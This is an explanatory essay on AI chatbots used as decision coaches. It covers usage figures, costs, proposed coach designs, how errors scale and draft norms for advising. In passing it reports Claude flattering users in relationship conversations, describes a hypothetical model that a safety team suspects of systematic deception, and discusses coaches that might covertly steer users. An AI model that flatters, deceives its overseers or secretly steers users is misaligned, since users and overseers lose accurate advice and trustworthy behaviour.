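# AI coaches for human decisions: scale, personalisation and the risks of superhuman advice

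## What an AI coach is and how many people use one

An AI coach is a chatbot set up to help a person make and carry out their own decisions, over one conversation or many. A company, an employer or the user may set it up. Much of today's coaching happens in general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which people ask about jobs, illnesses and marriages. Some writers want to build better chatbots specifically for coaching and offer them cheaply to everyone, and they expect the advice to become better than any human adviser's in time. Critics worry that such a coach would flatter its users or leave them unable to decide alone.

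In an ordinary case, a woman is offered a better-paid job in another city, but her partner wants to stay where they are. She describes this to a general chatbot and asks whether she should accept. Within seconds she typically gets a reply of a few hundred words. It includes a comparison of the raise with the rent in the new city, a reminder that a job is easier to reverse than a breakup, and a suggestion she may not have considered, such as asking the firm for two remote days a week. There are usually questions too, such as whether her partner objects to the city or the timing. If she presses for a verdict, she will often get one, hedged with conditions.

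The company behind a chatbot partly decides how readily it gives that verdict. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT shouldn't give an answer to a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" and should instead help the user think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons.

### The software

The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the program to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on grades for its own answers, so that it can hold a conversation. When the woman sends her message, the model produces a reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, which is called the context. The model has only the context and what its weights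 retain from training, so the partner's side of the story is missing unless she types it in.

Developers and users have a few ways to make a general model behave more like a coach. The easiest is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator places before the user's first message, usually out of the user's sight. A single line, such as "ask two questions before you recommend anything", can change the character of the advice. Another way is memory. The software around the model saves notes on earlier conversations, or searches the old transcripts, and adds what looks relevant to the new context without changing the model's weights. If a user mentioned in March that her father was ill, the model may bring up his illness in October.

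Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. The new behaviour then reaches everyone who uses that version of the model. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude flattered people in a quarter of conversations about relationships. In response, the company's researchers wrote artificial relationship dilemmas, had the model answer each one twice, and had a separate copy of Claude grade the answers against the company's written principles. They used the results to help train a later model, Claude Opus 4.7.

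### Reading a trial

The best evidence on whether a coach would help the woman comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the coach. Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 people who face a big decision. Half of them talk it over with a coach, and the other half are the control group. If the control group does nothing, the coached half might do better simply because they spent twenty minutes thinking about the problem, which they could have done without a coach. The test is harder and more informative if the control group spends the same twenty minutes searching the web or talking to a human adviser.

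Three months later everybody rates their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The coached half average 7.0 and the control group 6.6. To judge whether 0.4 points is a lot, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. The result is the effect size *d*:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of coached group} - \text{average of control group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

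If the standard deviation is 2, *d* is 0.2. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though these labels are rough. With a *d* of 0.2, a random person from the coached half scores higher than a random person from the other half about 56% of the time (assuming bell-shaped scores), compared with 50% by chance.

Chance also makes the estimate uncertain. With 500 people in each half of the trial, the 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from about 0.08 to 0.32. With 50 in each half, it would run from about −0.2 to 0.6, so the trial could not rule out that the coach did slight harm.

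Many outcomes are yes or no, such as whether someone has made up their mind after a month. If 40% of the control group and 50% of the coached group have done so, the difference is 10 percentage points, or a relative increase of 25%. The second figure sounds more impressive but describes the same result. Any such result is evidence about the model that the researchers tested, and developers now replace their models within months, while a trial can take a year to run and publish.

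### Where the definition draws the line

If the woman types her question into a search engine, it returns a ranked list of pages about relocation, and she has to work out how they apply to her. Search engines have become more like coaches since they began to put an AI summary above the links. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), from the polling organisation Pew Research Center, found that six in ten US adults say they read these summaries. But the summary is still of general pages about relocation and doesn't address her circumstances. A recommender system, which picks the next video or vacancy to show her, does tailor its output to her, and one may well have shown her the job advertisement. But it relies on her past clicks, and she never tells it what she wants from life.

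A therapist is a trained person who treats distress or disorder and answers to a professional body. Accountability also separates AI coaches from other professions. The Commercial Record (2026) points out that certified financial planners in the United States have a legal responsibility to give the most fitting advice, while AI tools have none. If a user follows an AI tool's advice and loses money, the user bears the loss.

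An agent is software that acts for the user, for example by accepting a job offer or giving notice on a flat. The same model can be both coach and agent in one window, so the difference is who takes the step. A coach may draft the acceptance letter, but the user sends it.

Companions are harder to separate from coaches. In *Beyond Chat*, a conceptual paper without new data, Zhou (2025) sorts supportive chatbots into companions, coaches, mediators and curators. Companions such as Replika offer emotional presence. Coaches use feedback to help the user develop a skill, and Zhou's main examples are tutors such as Khanmigo for schoolwork and Duolingo Max for languages. These differ somewhat from a coach for decisions, because a language tutor can check the user's answers against known correct ones. Zhou acknowledges that the roles overlap and also conflict, because heavy encouragement can hide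 a user's mistakes.

A clear example of an AI coach is the one Scott Criqui, a human resources executive in the Kansas City area, built for himself. He told Newsday that he uploaded a statement of his values and his personality test results, and that he now checks big decisions against this "personal coach" and has it suggest questions he should be asking himself.

A less clear case is someone who has customised nothing and asks ChatGPT a single question about a breakup. ChatGPT seems to count as an AI coach here, at least for the length of the conversation, because OpenAI set it up to help people think through such questions. The definition allows for a single conversation and doesn't require the user to have done the setup.

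The other borderline case is a companion. Suppose the woman puts her question to a character she has chatted with every night for a year, on an app designed to provide company. The reply might match ChatGPT's word for word, but the character isn't a coach by the definition because nobody set it up to help her decide. A companion app also may not be the best place to ask about moving in with or away from a partner. These points are about the app's design, though. The conversation itself serves the same purpose as one with ChatGPT, and polls count both.

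### How many people ask, and about what

The available figures cover people who ask a chatbot for advice, which is broader than using a coach. The most detailed come from Anthropic, whose researchers took a random sample of 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier then selected the conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, excluding requests for facts or general opinions. About 38,000 remained, or roughly 6%. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The rest were mostly about personal development, law, parenting, ethics and spirituality. Some of the questions carried high stakes, such as those about medication doses or the care of an infant. Each conversation was counted only under its most prominent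 topic. A question about a job offer that also affects a partner would probably count under careers, so the share for relationships may be too low.

The 6% is a share of conversations, so it is a poor measure of how many people ever ask Claude for advice about their lives. If someone asks about spreadsheets every day and about their life twice a year, almost all of their conversations fall in the other 94%. Claude's users are also not representative of the public.

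The published categories for ChatGPT fit less well. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises a 2025 study in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. Newsday reports a newer OpenAI figure of 9% in June 2026, for a "self-expression" category that also includes casual chat. The two figures are not comparable, but OpenAI says its category has more than doubled since August 2024.

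Polls get closer to counting people. In November 2026 the polling company Gallup published a study of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported that 68% had asked AI for advice, 82% had looked up information with it and 33% had used it as a companion. "Advice" is a broad term, so some of the 68% must have asked about things like essays and haircuts. Habits also vary a lot by country. Nearly half of the young people in the United States, Britain and Canada had used AI only a few times or not at all in the past month.

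The closest figure for adults is much lower. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a US poll from Elon University in May, found that 27% of adult internet users turn to AI for personal or social purposes, including some who only wanted entertainment. Of these users, 38% had asked for advice in the past six months on personal matters such as relationships, friendships or life choices. That is about 10% of all adult internet users. The gap between 68% and 10% is partly due to age, but probably due more to the question, since the Elon poll asked only about personal matters. Rainie and Husser (2026), in the tables to *The Rise of AI Companions*, report a modest age difference among these users. Of those under 45, 43% had asked for personal advice, compared with 30% of the rest.

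The same tables give a rough idea of how many people have taken a step towards setting up a coach. Of the 1,000 people in the group, 28% had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat or respond to them, which is equivalent to around 8% of adult internet users. Those instructions could be about anything, such as keeping answers short.

Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that, as of February 2026, 20% of US adults had used chatbots for medical advice, 20% for diet and fitness, and 10% for emotional support or advice. A tenth of adults is therefore a plausible order of magnitude for intimate questions, and health questions are at least twice as common. The exact numbers are less certain, because pollsters disagree even about how many people use the technology. Pew found that about half of adults use chatbots at all, while three months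 later *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% had used a language model in the past week. Growth over those months can hardly explain the whole gap, and much of it probably comes from differences in wording and recruitment.

Estimates of what AI advice replaces are partly guesswork because transcripts don't show whom a person would have asked otherwise, as Anthropic concedes. In its sample, 22% of people mentioned that they had also sought support from family, friends, professionals or other digital sources. The true share is likely higher, since people have no particular reason to tell a chatbot about it. When the Digital Wellness Lab (2026) asked teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France directly, more than half said they had taken the same topics to parents or peers.

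Others turned to AI because they had, or felt they had, nowhere else to go. Some told Claude that they could not afford or reach a professional. Anthropic does not say how many, but Gallup has asked about health. Among US adults who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 27% did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% could not, according to a Gallup survey reported by HealthDay (2026). The health research organisation KFF found that younger and poorer adults more often gave cost or trouble getting care as their reason, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. There are also barriers other than cost. In a YouGov survey, 13% of Americans said they had confided in a chatbot about a problem or secret that they had told no one else.

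## The argument for cheap coaching at scale, premise by premise

If people who can't afford a doctor already take their symptoms to a chatbot, a better chatbot could do them a lot of good. Jordan Arel, who works on existential risk and the long-term future, makes a similar case for coaching and takes it much further in *Artificial Wisdom*, a series of four posts on the Effective Altruism Forum from 11 to 14 July 2024. The 13 July post contains the designs for coaches.

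Arel wrote the essay for a contest announced in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (Cotton-Barratt and AI Impacts, 2024). The announcement starts from the idea that people's choices steer the world and that those choices depend on the best thinking available. It defines wisdom as thinking and planning that avoids large-scale errors. Arel adds a second definition, having good ultimate and intermediate goals, and treats intelligence as skill at reaching goals, whatever they are. People could fully control a very capable AI and still do terrible damage by asking it for the wrong thing. "Artificially wise" coaches are meant to make people wiser about what they ask for.

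### GitWise and AlphaWise

GitWise would be a public library of instructions for turning an ordinary chatbot into a coach. It is named after GitHub, where programmers share and improve each other's code. A user with a hard decision would first follow a guide to describing their goals, values, daily routine, some life history and what tends to motivate or discourage them. They would attach this description as a file or save it to the chatbot's memory. Then they would pick instructions for their kind of problem, such as a career change or a conflict between two values, and afterwards rate how well the instructions worked. Highly rated instructions would move up the list and build their contributor's reputation. Nobody would have to train a model, and the same instructions could be used with better models as AI companies release them. The "personal coach" that Scott Criqui built from his values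 and test results would make a reasonable first entry.

The library would include a bot for premortems and postmortems. In a premortem, people imagine that their project has failed and work out why. They do a postmortem after a real failure to find its causes. If a couple plan to open a café, the bot might ask them to imagine that it has closed down after eighteen months, list what went wrong with the lease, the staff and the first winter, and choose a precaution for each likely cause.

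Instructions alone would be enough for a basic version, but Arel would prefer a model trained for the job. Developers would show it the early history of a real project, have it predict what would go wrong, and then adjust its weights to bring its predictions closer to what happened. But a model trained on much of the internet may have memorised how the project ended, so it could score very well on historical cases without any foresight.

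AlphaWise is the more ambitious design. Arel wants to treat a human life as the kind of game AlphaGo played. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, had one neural network to propose moves and another to estimate the chance of winning from a position. A search procedure used both to look ahead.

Language models would read many biographies and score traits such as education, habits, social support and money for each year of a person's life, perhaps from 1 to 100. These scores and the person's surroundings are like a position in a board game, and decisions are the moves. Taking a job or leaving a marriage, for example, raises some scores and lowers others. The models would also score how the life turned out, including how happy and successful the person was and how much they helped or harmed others. From thousands of these lives, a network would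 learn which decisions tend to work out for which kinds of people. It could then practise in a simulated world of randomly generated characters, coaching some and checking whether they did better. A real user would enter their own position and goal and get recommended moves.

### The six steps

The argument for building such coaches goes roughly like this:

1. Once a coach exists, coaching one more person costs almost nothing.
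2. The coach can fit its advice to each person.
3. In time it will advise people better than any human coach.
4. People who get better advice make better decisions.
5. Some people have so much power that better decisions by them would avert very large errors.
6. Every improvement in AI also improves the coach, so human wisdom can keep pace with AI.

Arel doesn't number the steps, and the sixth is stated here more strongly than in the original, which claims only that people with AI coaches would fall less far behind AI than they would without them. Testing the claims about fit, superhuman advice and better decisions requires experiments with real users. We can largely check the other three using prices and some arithmetic.

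### What coaching costs

Human coaching is expensive. Executive coaches typically charge between $200 and $3,000 an hour, according to *$3,000 an hour* (Lazarus, 2025). Across all kinds of coaching, the average fee for a one-hour session in 2022 was $244, according to the International Coaching Federation's *2023 ICF Global Coaching Study* (2023). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* lists US subscription prices for ChatGPT as of January 2026, and its *Pricing* also lists a free plan.

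| Adviser | Price | Cost over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Executive coach, top of the range | $3,000 an hour | $156,000 (weekly hour) |
| Average human coach, 2022 | $244 an hour | $12,688 (weekly hour) |
| Executive coach, bottom of the range | $200 an hour | $10,400 (weekly hour) |
| ChatGPT Pro | $200 a month | $2,400 |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 a month | $240 |
| ChatGPT Go | $8 a month | $96 |
| ChatGPT free plan | $0 | $0 |

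So an average hour with a human coach costs about as much as a year of ChatGPT Plus. Human coaches are also scarce. The International Coaching Federation's *2025 ICF Global Coaching Study* (2025) counted 122,974 worldwide, with combined revenue of about $5.34 billion a year. At $244 an hour, that revenue would pay for about 22 million hours of coaching, or about 13 seconds a year for every adult on Earth. If everyone is to have a coach, nearly all coaches will have to be software.

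These are prices, but the first step is about what it costs to provide the coaching. Every reply uses computing power, and more of it when the model reasons for longer or reads more of the user's history. A company can also charge users less than it spends on them and make up the difference elsewhere, for example through ads, which OpenAI says the Go plan may include. "Almost nothing" is still about right for a short text conversation, but it is less accurate for the features that a coach needs most. In June 2026 the free plan had limited memory, the Go plan had longer memory, and the Plus plan had a more advanced reasoning model, so someone who can't pay gets a coach that retains less of what they have told it.

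The saving also shrinks where human coaching is cheap. *Faculty News & Research*, from the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business, describes a study of about 65,000 users of HealthifyMe, a fitness app founded in India. One plan gave users only Ria, the app's AI coach, for about $44 a month. Another added access to human coaches and cost $50. Over three months, people with both kinds of coach lost 74% more weight than people with Ria alone. This is weak evidence about what a human would add to a current general-purpose model, because Ria isn't one and because users who paid for a human coach may have been more determined from the start. The $6 price difference is stronger evidence that a company can sell some human contact for very little extra, at least if many clients share each coach.

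### Faults at the same scale

An AI coach with millions of users also repeats its mistakes. Suppose it has 10 million conversations a month and does harm in 1 of every 1,000, perhaps by telling someone to stop a medicine abruptly or to confront a violent partner. That is 10,000 cases a month. A human coach with the same failure rate and 20 sessions a week would cause about one a year.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because 10 million conversations with human coaches at that rate would also produce 10,000 cases. If human coaches did harm in 1 of every 100 conversations, moving everyone to the AI coach would prevent 90,000 cases. The more important difference is that an AI coach can do its harm all at once.

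Human coaches make their mistakes separately, but a flaw in a model can affect all its users at once because they share the same weights. If 99 of every 100 updates to the coach are harmless and the other one causes bad advice in a tenth of all conversations, the average rate of bad advice is still 1 in 1,000. But nobody sees a problem until the bad update, and then a million people get bad advice in a single month. A flawed entry at the top of GitWise's ratings could cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

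Sharing one model also has an advantage, because a developer who finds the fault can repair it for everyone at once, whereas nobody could retrain 123,000 human coaches in a week. But the fault is hard to find. If it appears in 1 in 1,000 conversations, a tester who reads 300 has a 74% chance of missing it, and needs to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The tester also has to recognise it, which is difficult because advice to quit a job looks much the same in a transcript whether it turns out well or badly.

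Even if only 1 in 1,000 conversations does harm, a regular user who has two a week for ten years (about 1,040 in total) has a roughly 65% chance of at least one harmful conversation.

### Powerful users

Arel hopes above all to reach a small number of critical people, such as AI researchers, government officials and the heads of large companies. A low price matters little to them because they can hire almost anyone. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, met a coach weekly for about 15 years, and Lazarus reports that Jeff Bezos and Bill Gates have also praised outside counsel. An AI coach helps people like this only if it gives better advice than the people they already employ, or is available when those people are asleep. The hope of averting very large errors therefore depends mostly on superhuman advice. Low cost supports the more modest hope of giving some help to a great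 many people who now have no adviser.

It is also unclear how many large errors come from a lack of wisdom. A chief executive may know that an early release is risky and go ahead because a competitor will. A coach can point out the risk, but this does not remove the competitive pressure. Premortems seem more promising for oversights, such as when nobody has asked what happens if the main supplier fails.

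A coach that helps powerful people with bad goals plan makes them more dangerous, and if it keeps pressing them to change their goals, they can switch to one that doesn't. Arel sees a related danger in the last design in the series, an AI that forecasts the consequences of decisions. AI agents with goals that nobody intended could use such forecasts too, and Arel doubts that speeding up this technology would be good. The same doubt seems to apply to AlphaWise, which would need much the same ability.

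We can't conclude much from the evidence on human coaching. Lazarus cites a 2019 survey by the consulting firm FMI in which 87% of those asked thought that executive coaching had paid off substantially. The survey recorded opinions, had no uncoached group for comparison, and didn't measure disasters averted. A proper trial would be very difficult. Suppose 1,000 leaders each have a 1% chance of making a grave error in a given year, and a coach cuts that chance by a fifth. With 500 leaders in each group, researchers would expect five grave errors without the coach and four with it. Random variation could easily produce or hide a difference that small.

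A supporter can reply that the coach is still worth the risk, because if a single error could kill millions of people, making it even very slightly less likely is worth almost any amount of money. But the coach could also talk a leader into such an error, and the same number of deaths has to be weighed against that chance. Nobody has good estimates of how likely the coach is to prevent an error or to cause one.

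### Keeping pace with AI

A coach built on a general model improves whenever the model does, but the person being coached still has to read the advice, question it and decide. Suppose a minister's staff use AI to produce 200 proposals a week. Discussing each one with a coach for 20 minutes would take about 67 hours. The coach could pick out the ten that matter most, as a good human adviser probably would, but then the minister is relying on its judgement about the other 190. The minister might then keep pace with AI in making decisions but fall behind in understanding them.

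Fast change also makes old lessons less useful. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* summarises the essays by Rudolf Laine that won the top prize. Laine distinguishes two ways of solving a problem. Direct optimisation means searching through the alternatives on the spot. Amortised optimisation means applying what was learned from past data and computation, and much of what people call wisdom is of this kind. It matters more when the world changes slowly, so its relative importance will probably decline as AI speeds things up. This is a problem for Arel, because a coach that has learned from past lives would be least reliable in the very period Arel worries about. Laine's model still suggests that such learning is unlikely to become irrelevant, and AIs may be very good at passing on what works because they are easy to copy.

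The philosopher David Manley, one of the judges, disagreed with Laine about what makes someone wise. In Manley's view, whether people who follow an inherited practice are wise or merely superstitious depends on whether they can give clear reasons for following it. Manley asked whether anyone should want systems whose seemingly deep insights people trust without being able to see the reasoning, and AlphaWise might well be such a system. *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, an essay that Manley recommends as a counterweight to Laine's, considers coupling AlphaGo to a language model so that it could comment on its moves. It guesses that it would be very hard to get useful reasons beyond justifications made up afterwards.

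### Whether AlphaWise could learn from biographies

Go suits machine learning unusually well because it has features that biographies lack. Both players can see the whole board, the rules never change, and every game ends with a clear result. AlphaGo could also play against itself as often as its developers liked.

Biographers mostly write about famous people. Suppose that of 10,000 founders who stake everything they own on one product, 100 become famous and 5,000 lose their savings. Of another 10,000 who are more cautious, 20 become famous and 500 lose their savings. If biographers write about the 120 famous founders and leave out the ruined ones, five out of six biographies are about founders who staked everything. A network trained on these books would learn that boldness leads to success. In the full group, boldness raised the chance of fame from 0.2% to 1%, but it also raised the chance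 of ruin from 5% to 50%.

The trait scores would be mostly guesswork. A biography rarely contains enough to say whether someone's social support at 31 was a 40 or a 70. Biographers also know how their subject's life turned out, so they tend to describe a future president's stubbornness at school as determination. The outcome then influences the scores that are supposed to predict it. Having a second model score the same book wouldn't help much, because both models would be relying on the same biographer. There are also too few lives for so many traits. Even 20 traits, each scored only as high or low, give over a million possible profiles, so the network would have to extrapolate from people who are only roughly similar to the user.

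Outcomes also arrive very late. Someone who chose a career at 22 in 1975 reached retirement age around 2018, and their career is evidence about a labour market that has largely disappeared.

Even a complete and accurate set of records would leave the problem of cause. Suppose people who took a year off in their twenties later rate their lives at 8.0 out of 10 on average, and everyone else at 7.0. The gap has two parts:

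$$\text{observed gap} = \text{effect of the year off} + \text{head start}$$

The head start is how much better the first group would have done anyway. If most of them had rich parents and would have reached 7.8 without the year off, the head start is 0.8 and the year added only 0.2. A coach that learned from the raw gap would recommend a year off to people without rich parents and predict five times the actual benefit. Researchers can correct for parental wealth if someone recorded it, but they can't correct for unrecorded differences between the groups.

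The simulated world doesn't solve this problem, because its designers would have to write the rules for how a divorce or a new job changes a person's happiness. They would have little need for AlphaWise if they already knew the true rules, and the system would become expert at whatever rules they wrote, even if those rules were wrong.

Arel concedes much of this. In the post on coaches, Arel admits to lacking the technical knowledge to say whether AlphaWise is feasible, names the shortage of usable data as probably the biggest difficulty, and presents the design as a long shot that might inspire something simpler. Arel also worries that work on artificial wisdom in general could draw talented people away from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Another worry is that a system that only seemed wise could make its users less careful.

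Chris Leong, another contestant whose essays AI Impacts also summarises, compared four ways to make an AI wise, none of which needs records of how lives turned out. Developers could train it to imitate people they consider wise, or train it on human demonstrations and feedback. They could also try to work out what wisdom is and build a system on those principles, or show decision-makers wise sayings and anecdotes and hope that some help. Imitation avoids having to score whole lives, but someone at the company has to decide who is wise.

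### Learning from users instead

The best reply to these objections is to drop the biographies and learn from users who agree to report what happened. Arel mentions this possibility and thinks such a system could gather enough data over a few years or decades if it had some other way to get started. It could start with short-term goals, such as asking for a raise, sleeping better or applying for five jobs by the end of the month. The coach would choose at random between two sensible-looking pieces of advice, then ask a few weeks later whether the user had reached the goal.

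Random choice removes the head start, because the two groups are alike on average before they get the advice. It also includes failures in the data, provided that people whose plans went wrong still answer the follow-up question. Scale multiplies a coach's faults, but it would also make some of them measurable. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 40% to 42% of users reaching their goal, researchers would need about 9,500 people in each group. A human coach with 30 clients could never run that test, but a chatbot with 10 million users could recruit for it in days.

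Short-term success can still mislead. A user may get the raise and then stay for another six years in a job that makes them miserable. The developers could keep surveying the same volunteers once a year, and after a decade they would have learned something about how advice affects a life that they could not learn from biographies. They would have replaced the model many times by then, but their findings about which advice helped might still hold. The method would be much less useful for heads of government, because there are only about 200 of them and they rarely face the same decision twice.

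## How a coach should handle a hard decision and a conflict of values

A developer might learn from millions of users' follow-up data which advice helps people get a raise, but the data would be less useful for advising someone who isn't sure they want one. Much then depends on how the coach advises. It can recommend a choice, ask questions and leave the conclusion to the user, or challenge how the user is framing or making the decision.

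### Recommending, asking and challenging

A recommendation works well when the user knows what they want and the coach knows more about how to get it. Someone who wants the cheapest of three phone contracts needs a name and a price, and would be annoyed by questions about what saving money means to them. Recommendations fail when the coach lacks a fact that would change the answer. The woman with the job offer, for example, may not have mentioned that her partner turned down a job abroad for her two years ago. They also fail when two sensible people with the same facts would choose differently, because the coach then has to rely on somebody's priorities and may not know the user's.

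Questions are best at bringing out what the user already half knows. OpenAI's policy on breakups, under which ChatGPT should ask questions and weigh pros and cons, relies on the user already having the useful information, and often the user doesn't. Suppose the new contract obliges the woman to repay her moving costs if she leaves within two years. If she doesn't know that such clauses exist, questions about her feelings won't reveal it. Questions can also seem evasive, and a user who has asked for an opinion three times and got a question each time will probably end the conversation.

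A challenge is useful when the user has framed the decision badly. The woman asks whether to move or stay, but two remote days a week might give her some of both. She may also be treating Friday's deadline as fixed without having asked for another week. But a challenge implies that the user has been thinking badly, so it tends to irritate more than a question does, especially if they already considered the point a month ago. It also doesn't help someone who can't change the arrangements. If the deadline can't be moved, advising her to take another month amounts to advising her to decline.

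### Forethought's draft

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (April 2026) suggests how an AI could combine these ways of advising. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how very rapid AI progress might go, offers the note as draft text for a model spec or constitution, the document in which an AI company sets out how its models should behave. The unnamed author invented situations in which people ask for advice, wrote the answers they hoped an AI would give, and compared them with what ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produced. The author spent a couple of days on the note and calls its conclusions very tentative.

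Under the draft, an AI that is asked for a recommendation and has enough context should give one. It should also help users see options they have missed, since people often describe a decision as a choice between two options when there are more. If a decision is unusually consequential, the AI should ask whether the user's approach suits the stakes, for example whether they should decide quickly, alone and with only the information they have now. It can mention biases, but as something anyone in the user's position might face.

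The draft also covers considerations that the user didn't ask about. In one scenario, an aide to a US senator has a dozen health bills and wants to know which two or three to prioritise. The senator cares about passing bills and about how they look to voters in her state. Forethought's preferred reply first answers the aide's question. It then adds separately that a bill on pandemic preparedness could matter enormously, while acknowledging that it isn't a political winner. Some of the real models also mentioned the bill's benefits, but only in passing.

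An AI that disagrees with a user should say so once, briefly, and then help, unless helping would cause serious harm. Forethought gives the example of an OpenAI executive who must divide computing power among four teams. The AI leans towards giving the alignment team more and admits that it is partly considering society's interests. The executive dismisses the team's worries as science fiction and asks how to present a minimal allocation. The AI replies that many experts take those worries seriously, then suggests an honest way to explain the small allocation.

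### Whether to pause a dangerous model

The longest worked case concerns the chief executive of a leading AI company. The safety team has seen worrying behaviour in the latest model and can't prove or rule out that the model is systematically deceptive. They want to pause development until they have better tools for examining its internals. Two competitors are rumoured to be close behind and don't seem to be pausing. The chief executive adds that their company has a better safety culture than either competitor.

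In Forethought's ideal reply, the AI acknowledges that both worries are real and suggests alternatives to simply pausing or carrying on. The company could publish its findings, take them to the government, or pause for 90 days with stated conditions for resuming. The chief executive could also call the competitors, because the rumours may be wrong. The AI then examines the chief executive's own judgement. The belief that the company has a better safety culture may be true, but it is self-serving and hard to check, and after years of work on a model it is hard to stop and let a rival win. Biases like these could lead someone never to pause, whatever the warning signs. So the AI asks under what conditions the chief executive would pause alone, and suggests publishing the answer. It also asks whether to involve the board, outside auditors and respected critics, and how the chief executive is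 coping with the strain.

The author judged the real models "fairly bad" on this case. They mostly analysed the strategic situation in too much detail and gave advice on what to do. They rarely questioned how the decision was being made or pointed out biases. In the case about computing power, the detail in an attached document seemed to distract them from the larger question.

This is one person's reading of a small number of answers to invented prompts, and the companies have released newer models since April. A proper test would have several people score the replies without knowing which came from a model. The ideal reply also contains more than a dozen suggestions, which is a weakness. A tired chief executive might well skim them and miss the suggestion to state in advance what would make them stop. That suggestion is probably the most valuable, because they could still use it if they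 rejected all the others.

### Preaching, and the thank-you test

The obvious objection is that the aide wanted bills that could pass and didn't ask the AI to promote one that might not. Forethought accepts that this behaviour could easily backfire by seeming preachy or judgemental, and that if the AI hid what it was doing, it could seem to be secretly trying to steer the user.

Even when a coach is open about the considerations it raises, the worry about an agenda remains, because somebody still chooses which ones come up. Forethought would like an AI to mention social impact as one possible aim when people ask about changing careers. If 100,000 people a month ask a popular coach about this, and one in a hundred takes a different job because it mentioned impact, that changes 1,000 careers a month. Each of those people could see the suggestion and reject it, but the coach might never have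 mentioned living nearer to ageing parents, which some of them would have cared about more.

Forethought's main safeguard is to test whether the user would thank the AI for the reframing, either now or in hindsight. The woman with the job offer would probably thank it for suggesting remote days, but the phone customer would not thank it for discussing thrift. In cases between these, the user may feel differently now than in hindsight. The draft tells the AI to hold back if the user would find a reframing frustrating, but also gives it more reason to speak up as the stakes rise. A chief executive who does not see their own bias is likely to be frustrated by hearing about it, and may be thankful only after something has gone wrong.

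The test also leaves out everyone except the user. The aide might never thank the AI for raising pandemics, even if millions of people would have reason to. For considerations like that one, Forethought relies more on whether a person of integrity would feel they really ought to mention it. That standard protects outsiders better, but it gives more influence to the opinions of whoever trained the model. A coach can avoid some guesswork by asking early whether the user wants help with their plan or criticism of it.

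### What a conflict of values is

Someone faces a conflict of values when they care about two things and can only get more of one by giving up some of the other. Other difficulties can look similar from outside. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes three ways in which people fall short of their own moral standards. They may lack information or handle it badly, like someone who wants to recycle a cup but doesn't know what it's made of. They may fail to apply their principles when they judge, as when a committed egalitarian has racist intuitions. Or they may judge well but fail to act on their judgment because of weakness of will.

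In all of these cases, there is a standard the person can fall short of. In a conflict of values, the person's standards favour different choices. If the woman would happily move if she could afford the new rent, she needs to know how much it is. If she has decided to stay but keeps putting off the email to the firm, she needs a push, perhaps a draft and a time to send it. But she might know every relevant fact and be able to carry out either plan, and still be stuck because she wants both the career and the life she has with her partner.

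Some made-up numbers show what is left to settle. Say she scores moving at 9 out of 10 for her career and 4 for her relationship, and staying at 5 and 8. If *w* is the share of the weight she gives to her career, the totals are:

$$\text{move} = 9w + 4(1-w) = 4 + 5w$$

$$\text{stay} = 5w + 8(1-w) = 8 - 3w$$

The totals are equal when *w* is 0.5. She should move if *w* is higher and stay if it is lower. Better information could change the scores, but she can't work out what *w* should be from a rent table. Psychologists call this relative weight, at the time she makes the judgement, a value priority.

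### The artificial moral adviser and its Socratic rival

Giubilini and Savulescu propose software that works from the user's own values. The user enters moral criteria, and the software gathers the relevant facts and recommends the option that best fits those criteria. Someone who cares about animal welfare and fair pay, for example, would get the name of a restaurant that does well on both. Most people don't have a worked-out moral theory, so the software could ask what they think is right in various situations and infer rules from their answers. It could also rank the alternatives, or take account of a partner's values when a choice affects both people. Its advice would always be conditional, telling users what they ought to do if they hold those principles.

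The main objection, from Lara and Deckers (2019) in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, is that the user of such an adviser is too passive. After choosing the values, the user only has to accept or reject the result, without needing to understand how the values led to it. If the adviser stopped working, the user might decide no better than before they had it. The adviser also gives users little reason to question the values they chose. Giubilini and Savulescu, however, expect it to teach people something by suggesting criteria they hadn't considered.

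A conflict of values poses a more basic difficulty, because the adviser needs weights that the woman doesn't have. If she types in 0.6 to get an answer, she has already settled the question herself. Giubilini and Savulescu have moved some way from the early design. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024), they and three co-authors object that earlier advisers, including their own, assume that personal morality stays fixed. They give the example of an environmentalist whose family lives a flight away, who may not know which commitment matters more until they choose, and whose choice may change what they value afterwards. The paper suggests a language model trained on the user's own writings and past decisions, which would infer values as they shift, but says its feasibility is uncertain.

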